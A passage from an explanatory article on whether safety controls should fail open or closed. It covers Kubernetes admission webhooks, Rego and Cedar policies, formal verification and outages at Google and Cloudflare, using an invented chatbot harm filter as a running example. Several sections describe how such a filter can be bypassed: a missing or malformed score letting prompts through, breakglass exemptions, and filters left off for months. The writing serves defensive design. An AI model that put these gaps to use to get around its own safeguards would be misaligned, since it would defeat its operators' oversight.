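Another, smaller set of false alarms was perhaps more worrying. Czerny and Heimdahl checked 14 pairs of conditions from two other parts of TCAS II. Five pairs passed immediately. The other nine had between 4 and 403 reported conflicts each, which the theorem prover reduced to between 1 and 46. The remaining conflicts seemed real when the researchers inspected them by hand. But the specification's maintainers replied that, in their version of the language, a transition from a higher-level state takes precedence over one from a lower-level state. Under that rule, none of the conflicts could happen.

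The invented chatbot entry also needs a precedence rule, because its filter can be switched off while its classifier has crashed. The entry requires "pass" in the first state and "refuse" in the second. The small table above avoids the problem only because it treats the filter's states as mutually exclusive. A program would report a conflict until somebody added a rule that "switched off" takes precedence, though an engineer might consider that obvious.

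Each of these added facts is an assumption about the real system. If a later software update makes it false, the program will keep dismissing a conflict that can now happen. A registry should therefore give these facts owners and tests, like any other entry. Better tools reduce the number of facts people must add by hand, but they take more effort to use. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, which describes several rounds of improvements to the RSML tool, concludes that theorem proving is often necessary to avoid large numbers of false reports.

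### States that nobody listed

A program can only check coverage against the list of states it is given. The A-7 checker found the missing behavior for Slewing because the variable was declared with three values and the tables covered only two. If only those two had been declared, the tables would have passed. Similarly, a registry that listed only "working" and "switched off" for a chatbot filter could score perfectly for coverage, even though the filter can also time out.

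A model's assumptions can also leave states out. SCR's model assumes that only one input changes at a time, so in the reactor example the program doesn't have to check what happens if an operator turns on the "Block" and "Reset" switches at the same instant. This assumption is reasonable for two switches but riskier for software controls that share a dependency, because a single fault can disable the filter and the logger together. The model also leaves out timing, which engineers have to specify separately, so "no reply in 2 seconds" would become a yes-or-no condition.

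A table with a catch-all rule such as "any other state: refuse" always passes the coverage check, so passing no longer shows that anyone has thought about the individual states. The rule may well help when something unforeseen happens, provided that the gateway notices. SCR's "no change" default shows how a catch-all can hide an omission. The chatbot filter is allowed to stay off for at most 60 minutes. If an SCR event table doesn't include the end of the 60 minutes as an event, the default keeps the filter off indefinitely, and the checker finds nothing missing.

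To avoid this, the running gateway could keep the catch-all while the coverage check ignores it. The program would then report every known state that relies on the catch-all, and a person could decide whether refusal is right for each one. It would still miss any state that nobody had listed.

A complete table can still contain bad decisions. To find them, somebody has to write a separate list of what must never happen. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) compares two descriptions of the same system, one of how it operates and one of the properties it must have. This kind of check found a safety violation in a contractor's specification.

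For the chatbot, one such property might be that no request passes both unfiltered and unlogged. The repaired table satisfies it. If the engineers had instead resolved the conflict in the bottom row by always letting requests pass while the filter is off, the table would still have been complete and consistent, but it would have let requests through unfiltered and unlogged whenever the logger was also down.

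### Proving that the code matches the table

All of these checks apply to the written requirements, but the running gateway may behave differently. A *formal proof* can show that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers, and another program can check each step of the proof. Until recently, this took too much work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that manages the hardware), took 20 person-years.

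In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started with existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. A proof can cover every input up to some size, not just the ones a test tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the proofs show that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to patch some of the libraries before it could complete the proofs.

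The proofs have 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The formal proof of the four-color theorem, a 2005 landmark in computer-checked mathematics, has about 60,000 (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). Nobody has to read all 180 million lines, because a proof with a mistake fails the automatic check.

The comparison with seL4 is inexact because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much broader claim than that a program does not crash. But other work also suggests a large fall in the human effort needed. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language to another and verified the result. This took about two person-days, and the company estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

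People still need to check that the statement being proved is the right one. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct, a cryptography company, describes using Claude to verify some of its own mathematics. The proofs needed little human involvement, but staff had to review the formal statements. To make this easier, they had Claude put each statement next to its English version. The work exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, which claimed a slightly stronger privacy guarantee than one of the company's protocols provides.

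AI can also write the formal statements, though it is harder to tell whether they are right. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER, but the benchmark's scoring accepted only 81.3 percent. Some of that gap may be due to strict scoring. For a control registry, a person would still have to settle such disagreements, because a proof can be correct even when the specification it is checked against is wrong.

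The October proofs would not be enough for the chatbot filter. A gateway that passed every request unchecked might never crash, so it could satisfy the same property. The filter would need a different theorem, such as "if no valid score arrives within two seconds, the gateway refuses the request". This would probably be harder to prove because it involves a clock, a network and a second program that may be slow or not running. The October proofs cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

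A proof of the gateway's code cannot establish that the classifier recognizes dangerous requests, because nobody has a formal definition of a dangerous request. It also does not determine which settings operators use. The flag that turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors could have done so even if the filter code had a complete proof.

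## How does policy-as-code enforce a declared failure behavior?

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs much of the world's cloud software, lets operators choose what happens when a safety check does not respond. An operator writes the choice as one word in a configuration file, and Kubernetes applies it whenever the check fails.

Kubernetes manages groups of machines called clusters. Every request to change a cluster, such as starting or deleting a program, goes to its *API server*. Operators can make the API server call an outside service, an *admission webhook*, before it accepts a change. Policy-as-code often runs in these webhooks.

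### One request through Kubernetes

Suppose a company runs its chatbot on Kubernetes and has a rule that no copy may start without its request filter. An engineer submits a request to start a new copy. According to Kubernetes' official reference, *Dynamic Admission Control*, the API server first calls any *mutating* webhooks, which can alter the request, for example by filling in a missing setting. It then calls the *validating* webhooks, which can only accept or refuse the request. Each webhook receives the proposed change and the name of the user who asked for it.

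The policy service must reply with the request's identification number and a field called `allowed`. If the field is true, the request moves on. If it is false, the API server rejects the request and passes on any explanation the service gives.

The service may also crash, send a reply that the API server can't read, or take too long. The time limit is 10 seconds unless the operator sets another, between 1 and 30. When the call fails, the API server follows the `failurePolicy` field in the webhook's configuration. `Fail` rejects the request, so the check fails closed. `Ignore` lets the request continue without the check, so it fails open. Here is the relevant part of a configuration for the chatbot rule:

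```yaml
webhooks:
- name: chatbot-needs-filter.example.com
  rules:
  - operations: ["CREATE"]
    apiGroups: [""]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    resources: ["pods"]
  timeoutSeconds: 2
  failurePolicy: Fail
```

The API server makes this decision without the policy service, which is sensible because the service may not be running.

A single `failurePolicy` value covers many kinds of failure. For example, an upgrade can leave the API server unable to send any version of the message that the service accepts, so every call fails and the policy applies to each one. The invented filter entry from the first section had separate lines for a slow reply, an invalid reply and a crash, and each line also required an alert to the owner. `failurePolicy` has only two possible values, and neither sends an alert.

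The API server counts rejections and labels each with its cause. In the reference's sample output, one webhook rejected 13 requests on purpose, while two others each caused one rejection by timing out or sending an invalid reply. The counter covers only rejections, so an operator who has chosen `Ignore` can't use it to find the requests that went through unchecked.

### Requests that never reach the check

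The API server applies `failurePolicy` only to requests that were supposed to go to the webhook. Operators can exempt requests by type, label, or part of the cluster, or with short expressions called match conditions.

Some exemptions are necessary. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that rejects any program without a certain label, but whose own program lacks that label. If the machine it runs on breaks down, the webhook blocks its own replacement. The same guide advises operators to exempt the core system's programs. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes by default does not call webhooks for certain read-only requests about users' identities and permissions.

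Other exemptions are easier to abuse or forget. The Kubernetes reference warns that if a webhook selects requests by their labels, users may be able to skip the check by changing a label. A webhook can also miss requests because Kubernetes offers the same kind of object through several versions of its interface. A rule written for an old version stops catching requests once Kubernetes removes that version and everyone uses the new one, even though the configuration file hasn't changed.

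A match condition can also work as an emergency override. One example in the reference skips the webhook for users with a special "breakglass" permission. This condition is an executable version of the filter entry's `may_switch_off` line, but without the 60-minute limit.

A cluster could therefore have `Fail` on every webhook and still accept a request that nothing has checked.

### A default that nobody chose

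If an operator leaves out `failurePolicy`, Kubernetes uses `Fail` in the current version of the webhook interface, `v1`. It used `Ignore` in the earlier version, `v1beta1`. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* lists this among the notable changes for operators, who had to move to `v1` by release 1.22, when Kubernetes stopped serving `v1beta1`. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes 1.22 deprecated APIs* adds that the default time limit fell from 30 seconds to 10 at the same time.

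An operator who had never written a `failurePolicy` line could therefore reverse what happened on a failure just by moving a file to the new version. The operator chose neither behavior, though `Fail` may well be the better default for a security check.

It is also hard to tell later whether anyone chose the failure behavior. Kubernetes fills in the default when it stores the configuration, so the stored copy shows `failurePolicy: Fail` whether an engineer chose that value or left the field unset. A registry copied from stored configurations would therefore list a failure behavior for every control without showing which ones had been chosen deliberately.

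Kubernetes could have required operators to set `failurePolicy`, because it requires them to set `admissionReviewVersions`, which lists the message versions that the service accepts. The first sample configuration in the Kubernetes reference includes `admissionReviewVersions` but omits `failurePolicy`.

The right value also varies by check, so no single default suits them all. Kubernetes' *secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) suggests that critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open. For mutating webhooks, the Kubernetes guide to good practices recommends `Ignore`, the opposite of the default, together with a validating check on the finished request. An outage of the mutating webhook then doesn't block requests that already comply, and the validating check still catches those that don't. This works only if the two are recorded as a pair, because if someone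 removed the validating check, nothing would catch noncompliant requests during an outage of the mutating webhook.

Tools that run on Kubernetes often set their own failure policy. Gatekeeper is a webhook that evaluates rules written for Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. According to *Customizing Admission Behavior*, Gatekeeper installs two checks. The main one tests requests against the operator's rules and uses `Ignore`. The other uses `Fail` and guards the labels that exempt a section of the cluster from those rules. The developers chose `Ignore` for the main check because they can't know how reliable the webhook will be on someone else's cluster and don't want it to block everything by default. They chose `Fail` for the label check because it runs only when someone changes one of those sections, so an outage there disrupts little.

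These are two separate decisions, each with a reason, which is close to what a strict registry requires. However, the reason for the main check has changed. According to an older Gatekeeper readme, the webhook failed open because it ran as a single copy, and the developers would probably switch to `Fail` once it could run as several. Chainguard's *gatekeeper*, a catalog page with the default settings, now shows three copies and a three-second time limit, but still `Ignore`. The original reason no longer holds, but the newer one is fair, particularly because a webhook that fails closed can stop a cluster from repairing itself.

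Gatekeeper also audits what is already in the cluster, so it can report a forbidden program that got in during an outage. It can't report a forbidden deletion, because the deleted object is gone. `Fail` therefore matters more for a rule against deleting something, such as a log store, than for a rule about what may start.

KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run, has the same `Ignore` default as Gatekeeper, according to *Admission Webhooks*, its instructions for version 2.14. Anyone who installs either tool without changing its settings therefore gets `Ignore`, even though a webhook written from scratch gets `Fail` if the field is omitted.

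### When a rule cannot be evaluated

`failurePolicy` applies when the call to the policy service fails. But a service that is running normally may reply `allowed: true` because it could not evaluate one of its rules. The API server then has a valid response, so it does not apply `failurePolicy`.

What happens in that case depends on the policy language. OPA's language is Rego, in which an expression that refers to missing data is neither true nor false but *undefined*. Here are two ways to write the chatbot rule, which passes a request if its harm score is below 0.8:

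```rego
# Version A
default allow := false
allow if input.score < 0.8

# Version B
default allow := false
allow if not harmful
harmful if input.score >= 0.8
```

The two versions give the same result for every numerical score, but they differ when the classifier has crashed and the request arrives with no score. In version A, the comparison is undefined, so the rule does not apply, `allow` keeps its default value of false, and the gateway refuses the request. In version B, `harmful` is undefined. Rego's `not` treats undefined the same way as false, so `not harmful` is true and the request passes, even though version B, like version A, has a line that appears to make refusal the default.

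Gatekeeper's rules resemble version B. Each rule lists violations, and Gatekeeper accepts a request if the list is empty. A rule against programs that reserve more than 4 gigabytes of memory lists no violation for a request that omits the memory field, unless the rule's author has added a line for that case.

If version A had no default line, OPA's reply would contain no result, and the calling program would have to interpret the missing result. Rego's built-in functions usually behave similarly. For example, dividing by zero gives an undefined result, although operators can choose a strict mode that stops with an error.

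Rego stops if two rules give the same variable different values. This is the consistency rule from the previous section, but OPA applies it while evaluating a live request. It therefore finds the conflict only when a request satisfies both rules, which could be months after release.

Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed, refuses requests by default. It allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. If a policy raises an error, Cedar skips it and decides based on the rest.

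```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendPrompt", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendPrompt", resource)
when { context.score >= 80 };
```

The first policy lets anyone send any prompt. The second forbids prompts with a harm score of 80 or more out of 100. If a prompt has no score, Cedar gets an error when it tries to read one and skips the second policy. The first policy still applies, so Cedar allows the prompt. Cedar's default refusal doesn't block it, because that default applies only when no policy permits the request.

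There is a good argument for skipping policies that produce errors. A large company may have hundreds of policies, and if any error led to refusal, one badly written policy could block every request. Skipping a broken permission is also safe because it can only take access away, but skipping a broken prohibition can allow a request that should have been refused. Cedar returns a list of errors with its decision, so a gateway could refuse any request that produced an error, but somebody has to program it to do that.

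One repair is to have the prohibition also apply when the score is missing:

```cedar
when { !(context has score) || context.score >= 80 }
```

This handles a missing score but not a score that arrives as text. Comparing text with a number raises an error, and Cedar skips the prohibition again. It is safer to move the condition into the permission:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendPrompt", resource)
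when { context has score && context.score < 80 };
```

Any error now removes the permission, so Cedar refuses the prompt unless another policy permits the same action. If a colleague later adds a broad permission for internal testers, the testers' prompts will pass even without a score.

Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a declared description of the data before the policies are used. If the description marks the score as optional, the validator rejects the original prohibition because the prohibition reads the score without checking that there is one. If the description marks the score as always present, the validator accepts the policy, and a missing score causes a problem only when the policy is in use. The A-7 checker depended on people's declarations in the same way.

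### Refusing to deploy an incomplete entry

Policy-as-code can also check the registry itself. This rule, written in Rego, blocks the release of any component unless its registry entry declares what it does in four failed states:

```rego
package deployment

must_declare := {"no_reply", "invalid_reply", "crashed", "no_valid_settings"}
permitted := {"refuse", "pass", "use_last_valid"}

default deploy := false

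deploy if {
  entry := data.registry[input.component]
  every state in must_declare {
    entry.states[state] in permitted
  }
}
```

The rule looks up the component's entry and checks the four states. If a state is missing or its value is misspelled, such as "refsue" for "refuse", the release does not go ahead. The release also does not go ahead if the component has no entry, because the lookup is undefined and `deploy` stays false.

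A Rego rule written as a prohibition, such as "block the release if the entry has no behavior for a crash", would let through a component with no entry at all, because there would be no entry to check. An engineer might find this form more natural to write.

Unlike `failurePolicy`, the four states have no default values, so someone has to enter a value for each. This is the rule's main advantage, but it is modest, because a team in a hurry could copy "refuse" into all four lines from a template. The rule would also accept `use_last_valid` as the behavior for `no_valid_settings`, which is impossible because there would be no valid settings to use. Requiring a name and a reason beside each choice would make careless entries easier to spot, but a person would still have to read them.

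The rule cannot detect a fifth state missing from the list, or a component started outside the release process. It also cannot verify that a component does what its entry declares.

Another rule could compare the entry with the configuration that accompanies it. If the registry has "refuse" for a Kubernetes webhook, the configuration file should contain `failurePolicy: Fail`. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that Kubernetes does not send changes to webhook configurations through webhooks, so that operators can always remove a broken one. The comparison therefore has to run earlier, when engineers submit the files, or later, as a scan of the stored settings. Kubernetes fills in defaults before it stores the settings, so a scan would always find a value, and only the original file would show whether anyone wrote the line.

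Even when the configuration matches the declared behavior, the system may behave differently. Red Hat's bug report *Webhook OpenShift timeout set to 13s* describes a case in version 4.10 of OpenShift, the company's edition of Kubernetes, where the API server ignored longer time limits declared by operators and gave up after 13 seconds. According to Gatekeeper's instructions, if the webhook's time limit is longer than the limit for the whole request, the request fails before `failurePolicy` takes effect, so it is blocked even if an operator has set the policy to `Ignore`.

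If a company ran the deployment rule through Gatekeeper with the default settings, an outage of Gatekeeper would let incomplete components into the cluster.

### Proposals for AI agents

Several recent proposals apply policy-as-code to AI agents. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies an agent and specifies what it may do. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. The file also covers matters such as logging, time-limited exceptions and performance targets. A validator rejects a file that lacks any of ten required sections and makes some checks across sections, such as that the end date is not before the start date.

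Mavračić wrote example cards for a bank's payment agent, a medical triage assistant and a military planning assistant, and all of them passed the validator. The cards show that the format can express rules from different fields, but Mavračić reports no measurements from agents in use.

None of the ten required sections or the six required fields in a rule is for stating what happens if the program that enforces the card crashes or times out. An author can still choose to write some failure behavior into the rules. For example, the triage card requires escalation if any of the patient's vital signs are missing, but a card without that requirement could also be valid.

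Mavračić does not list coverage or consistency, in the sense of the previous section, among the checks, and the bank example shows why they would help. The paper prints three of the example's rules. The first allows payments of up to 2,000 to a known recipient if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is low. The second escalates payments for reasons such as a high risk score, an untrusted device or a mismatched location. The third denies payments with serious problems, such as a hit on a sanctions list. A payment of 5,000 to a known recipient, with nothing suspicious about it, is too large for the first rule and triggers neither of the others, so these three rules do not cover it. A payment of 100 with a mismatched location can satisfy both the first rule and the second. A solver could have found both cases in seconds, though other rules in the card or an order of precedence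 might settle them.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system for managing the files that instruct AI coding tools. The system keeps approved agent definitions in a registry, gives each agent a permission level, and translates each definition into the formats of seven coding tools. It does not install a definition that someone has altered or that exceeds the agent's permission level. It also blocks certain dangerous commands.

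Madatha tested the system on 237 definitions, all of which translated without errors into the seven formats. The system also caught all 45 violations that Madatha then introduced (10 altered files, 15 agents with excessive permissions and 20 forbidden commands or file locations). Madatha says these tests "carry no information about field effectiveness or developer outcomes", since the violations were built to match the detectors. They are still useful as conformance tests, because a detector that missed one of them would have been broken.

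The same paper provides field evidence of the problem, but not of the proposed solution. Madatha examined 10,008 public code repositories and found that only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files declared permissions. The exact number is uncertain because the program that searched for these declarations was fragile. The paper's headline result is that about 10 percent of configuration files are exact copies from other projects. This is less informative about agents than it seems, because about four-fifths of the files in that calculation are ordinary automation scripts.

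Madatha's system mostly fails closed. A failed integrity check stops an installation, and the command blocker for one tool, Cursor, is set to `failClosed: true`. But Madatha made these choices once, for the whole system. An agent's definition lists its instructions, tools and permission level, and the paper describes no field for what should happen when one of the agent's controls fails. Enforcement also depends on the coding tool. Claude Code enforces the list of permitted tools when a session starts, whereas four of the seven target tools have little or no enforcement while the agent runs. A restriction in the same definition could therefore be enforced in one tool but not in another.

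*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on governance in machine-learning pipelines, the automated steps that train, test and release models. Several of the studies use policy-as-code to block a release. In one design, by Butt and colleagues, a model can't move to the next stage unless the required evidence satisfies the policies. The review calls this "fail-closed", though the term covers less there than in a control registry. The design specifies what happens when evidence is missing before release, but not what happens if a filter times out a month later.

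Nirujan and colleagues found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings. One study they cite looked at 53,925 open-source repositories and found that developers were much more likely to adopt simple tools for tracking experiments than tools for monitoring models after release. Another examined 85 projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation and found that their logs rarely covered any of these.

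The review doesn't show how many of the 44 designs declare a failure behavior, because the reviewers recorded each study's mechanism, its evaluation and the evidence it produced, among other things, but not what the mechanism does when it breaks. The selection of studies is also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently judged which full papers to include, and their agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They settled the differences by discussion.

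## Should a failed control block work or let it through?

Kubernetes lets an operator choose whether a control fails closed (`Fail`) or open (`Ignore`). The right choice depends on whether the harm that could get through before someone repairs the control is worse than the loss of the legitimate work it would block.

Suppose *n* harmful requests and *m* legitimate ones arrive during a failure. Let *H* be the average harm from a harmful request that gets through, and *B* the average cost of blocking a legitimate one. Failing closed is cheaper if

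n × H > m × B

For example, a chatbot's filter might break down for half an hour, during which about 100,000 requests arrive, ten of them harmful. If blocking a legitimate request costs 10 cents on average, failing closed costs about $10,000, whatever the filter is for. The harm from failing open depends on which harmful requests get through.

| What the filter blocks | Harm per request | Cost of failing open | Cheaper choice |
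|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | $5 | $50 | Fail open |
| Help with biological weapons | $100,000 | $1 million | Fail closed |

The $100,000 is the expected damage from a 1 in 10,000 chance that an answer contributes to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. All of these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of the last one. But the two choices cost the same when a harmful request does about $1,000 of damage, and it is easier to judge whether the damage is above or below $1,000 than to estimate it exactly.

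The formula assumes that the failure lasts equally long either way, which is often wrong. Users complain within minutes when a chatbot stops working, but they may never notice that its filter has failed. If a failed insult filter costs $50 per half hour, leaving it open for a little over four days would cost more than the half-hour outage.

Failing closed can also create hidden risks. After a Cloudflare outage in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services. Staff who do this may bypass the company's other controls as well as the failed one.

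### The quota check that stopped Google Cloud

On 12 June 2025, a check on customers' usage limits took down much of Google Cloud. Requests to Google's cloud services pass through Service Control, a program that checks that the caller has permission and is within its usage quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's report on the outage.

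On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it one region at a time, which is meant to expose faults early. But the faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change happened during the release, so the release never tested it.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to read a missing value and had no error handling for that case, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

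Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new code everywhere, using a "red button" built for that purpose. Some larger regions took longer to recover. In one, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down the system Google uses to report outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

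Nothing in Google's report suggests that anyone had decided a blank field should block every request. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, found that identical requests during the outage could time out, return a server error, be refused or succeed, depending on where they went. ThousandEyes' tests of Spotify mostly returned "unauthorized", which the company attributes to copies of Service Control that treated the blank fields as "no permission".

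Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open. This is easy to defend for a quota check, because if the check is down for an hour, a few customers may use more than their share, which is a small harm compared with stopping everyone. Google's engineers had in effect already made this choice when they ended the outage by bypassing the check, according to the early analysis quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*.

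But Service Control also checks permissions. If that check failed open, strangers might be able to read a customer's data. Google's promise does not distinguish between the two checks, but a registry would need a separate entry for each.

### Cloudflare: old settings first

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began when a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. This more than doubled the length of a settings file, and the oversized file crashed Cloudflare's newer routing software. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes from a partly updated database, so some files were good and others bad. Prince says the network kept failing and recovering, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after staff had restored an older file.

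The next outage, on 5 December, started with an attempt to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They used an established "killswitch" that nobody had applied to this type of rule before. The older routing software skipped the rule as intended, but then tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and returned an error.

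According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28 percent of the company's web traffic. TechInformed reports that the status pages of Claude.ai and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase recorded outages. The bug was many years old. Nobody had tested this rule in its "switched off" state, and the switch was meant for emergencies.

Cloudflare announced the same day that it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" with software that fails open. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that such decisions trade one risk for another. Rushing out a security fix puts reliability at risk, while failing open favors reliability but puts security at risk.

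The program Cloudflare completed in spring 2026 was more selective than the one it announced in December. A failing system first falls back to its old settings. If it can't, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to have the bot detector fail open, so if the November fault recurred, websites would keep running with outdated bot scores or, at worst, none.

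Running a failed control on its last valid settings is often better than blocking work or letting it through unchecked, because old settings preserve most of the protection and block little legitimate work. A bot detector with settings from an hour ago misses only the newest tricks. But the protection weakens as the settings age, which is why Cloudflare refreshes its bot detector's settings file every few minutes to keep up with attackers. A registry entry with the rule "use last valid settings" therefore also needs a maximum age, which Cloudflare's summary of its rule does not include.

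In May 2026, the organization that runs Germany's .de addresses published faulty signatures for them. Address-lookup services use these signatures to reject forged answers, and a service that finds a bad signature normally gives no answer at all, so millions of sites became unreachable. Cloudflare's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* describes how its lookup service reduced the impact by giving out stored answers that had passed their expiry time, though many users still could not reach .de sites. Cloudflare then failed open for .de alone by bypassing the signature check. Quad9 did the same under a published policy and restored the check once the fault was fixed, according to its *DE ccTLD Issue Identified* (2026).

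Cloudflare's teams also reviewed how each critical product could fail, both by hand and with programs, and removed unnecessary dependencies. To stop old mistakes from returning, the company relies on written rules that its AI reviewers enforce. One rule bans `.unwrap()`, the programming shortcut that caused the November crash, from almost all code outside tests. The shortcut crashes the program if an operation fails.

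InfoQ (2026) reports that by August 2026 the AI code reviewer had flagged almost 230,000 departures from the rules that year and withheld approval in nearly 16,000 cases. This is good evidence that Cloudflare uses the rules, but the counts don't show how many flags were correct or how many faults the reviewer missed. The ban on `.unwrap()` requires engineers to write code for the case where an operation fails, but leaves them to decide whether to pass or refuse the request.

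### When an attacker can cause the failure

These outages were accidents, but an attacker who can make a control fail will send harmful requests while nothing is checking them. If 1,000 harmful requests reach the broken chatbot filter instead of ten, failing closed is cheaper whenever the harm per request exceeds about $10, rather than $1,000.

Web browsers faced this choice for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the site. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Browsers used to check for revocation by contacting the authority's server, but they did not always get a response. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, may block everything except its own login page. Most browsers therefore failed open. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes an older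 default, under which Firefox ignored the check if it received no valid response within two seconds.

But a thief can use a stolen key only by intercepting the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually also block the query to the authority. Google's Adam Langley compared these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012).

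Kirk Hall disagreed in a 2017 exchange in the CA/Browser Forum's *Certificate lifetimes*, arguing that if 90 percent of queries got an answer, users would still be much safer than with no check. That would be right if queries failed at random, but an attacker who controls the network can make sure that a victim's queries are among the 10 percent that fail. Hall's argument works better where the attacker does not control the network. Langley accepted in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that a check that fails open is still useful for signed programs, because someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually can't block the victim's queries.

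Failing closed would have allowed a different attack, in which flooding one authority's servers could make large numbers of websites unreachable. Langley doubted that the authorities could afford to defend against this.

Browser makers found a way to avoid this choice. Chrome stopped making most live queries in 2012 and instead receives a regularly updated list of revoked certificates. If the updates stop, it keeps using the old list. An attacker now has to block every update from the moment of revocation, rather than just one query during the attack.

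Chrome's list is incomplete, though. Langley had hoped to include only the revocations that mattered for security, but authorities often did not say which those were. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, about half of all revocations come without a reason, and Chrome's list covers only about 1 percent of the total. In 2025, Firefox began using a compressed list of all the revocations in public certificate logs, about four million. It updates the list every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day.

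Authorities have been closing the old query servers as well. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, closed its servers in August 2025. At their peak, they handled about 340 billion queries a month. The main reason for the closure was privacy, because each query revealed to the authority which site a person was visiting (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

Another remedy is to make certificates expire sooner. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. McPherrin (2026) reports in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that it has no plans to make them the default. From March 2029, industry rules will limit all new certificates to 47 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

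Expiry fails closed without needing a message that an attacker could block. But a site goes down if its owner doesn't renew in time. Halving a 90-day lifetime is also unlikely to help much, according to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), since attackers need only minutes or hours. The principle still suits a control registry. The 60-minute limit on switching off the invented chatbot filter works the same way, because the permission ends unless someone renews it.

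### Whose costs count

The person who chooses the failure behavior may not bear the full cost of a wrong choice. Suppose the chatbot company would pay for the whole $10,000 outage but, through lawsuits and lost customers, for only 0.5 percent of the harm from dangerous answers. The ten answers about biological weapons would then cost the company $5,000, so it would save money by failing open, even though the total harm would be $1 million.

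Outages are also much easier to see than missed threats. During Cloudflare's November outage, Access, which checks who may enter customers' internal applications, blocked most people who tried to log in and showed each of them an error page. The company's email filter lost a source of information about senders but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare observed "no critical customer impact" from the reduced accuracy. That may well be true, but missed scams are harder to count because they don't produce error pages.

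This also skews the public record. Google and Cloudflare published timelines, nearly to the minute, of failures that stopped traffic. A control that fails open may leave nothing to investigate. Anthropic accidentally switched off AI filters for contractors, and they stayed off for eleven months. After an outage, engineers have a detailed account of the harm from failing closed, but often none of the harm from failing open. Google and Cloudflare are probably right to let traffic through when a quota check or a bot detector breaks. But an operator that learned only from its outages would gradually make every control fail open, including those that should fail closed.

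A company can also have an incentive to block too much, for example if a regulator fines it for every harmful answer but not for refusing legitimate users.

A registry can't remove these incentives, but it can make the choice easier to challenge. Here is a fuller version of one line from the invented filter entry:

```yaml
state: no reply in 2 seconds
behavior: refuse, log, alert owner
reason: one dangerous answer could do far more harm
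        than a half-hour outage
assumes: attackers can slow the classifier by flooding it
proposed_by: safeguards team
approved_by: head of biosecurity, who has no uptime target
review: every 6 months, or after any outage
```

If the registry doesn't record why the filter refuses requests when it fails, an engineer who inherits it after a bad outage may think only of the outage and change "refuse" to "pass". If the reason is recorded, the engineer can check whether the facts behind it have changed. For example, the case for refusing is weaker if the company has since given the classifier so much spare capacity that attackers can't slow it down, though a dangerous answer would still do as much harm.

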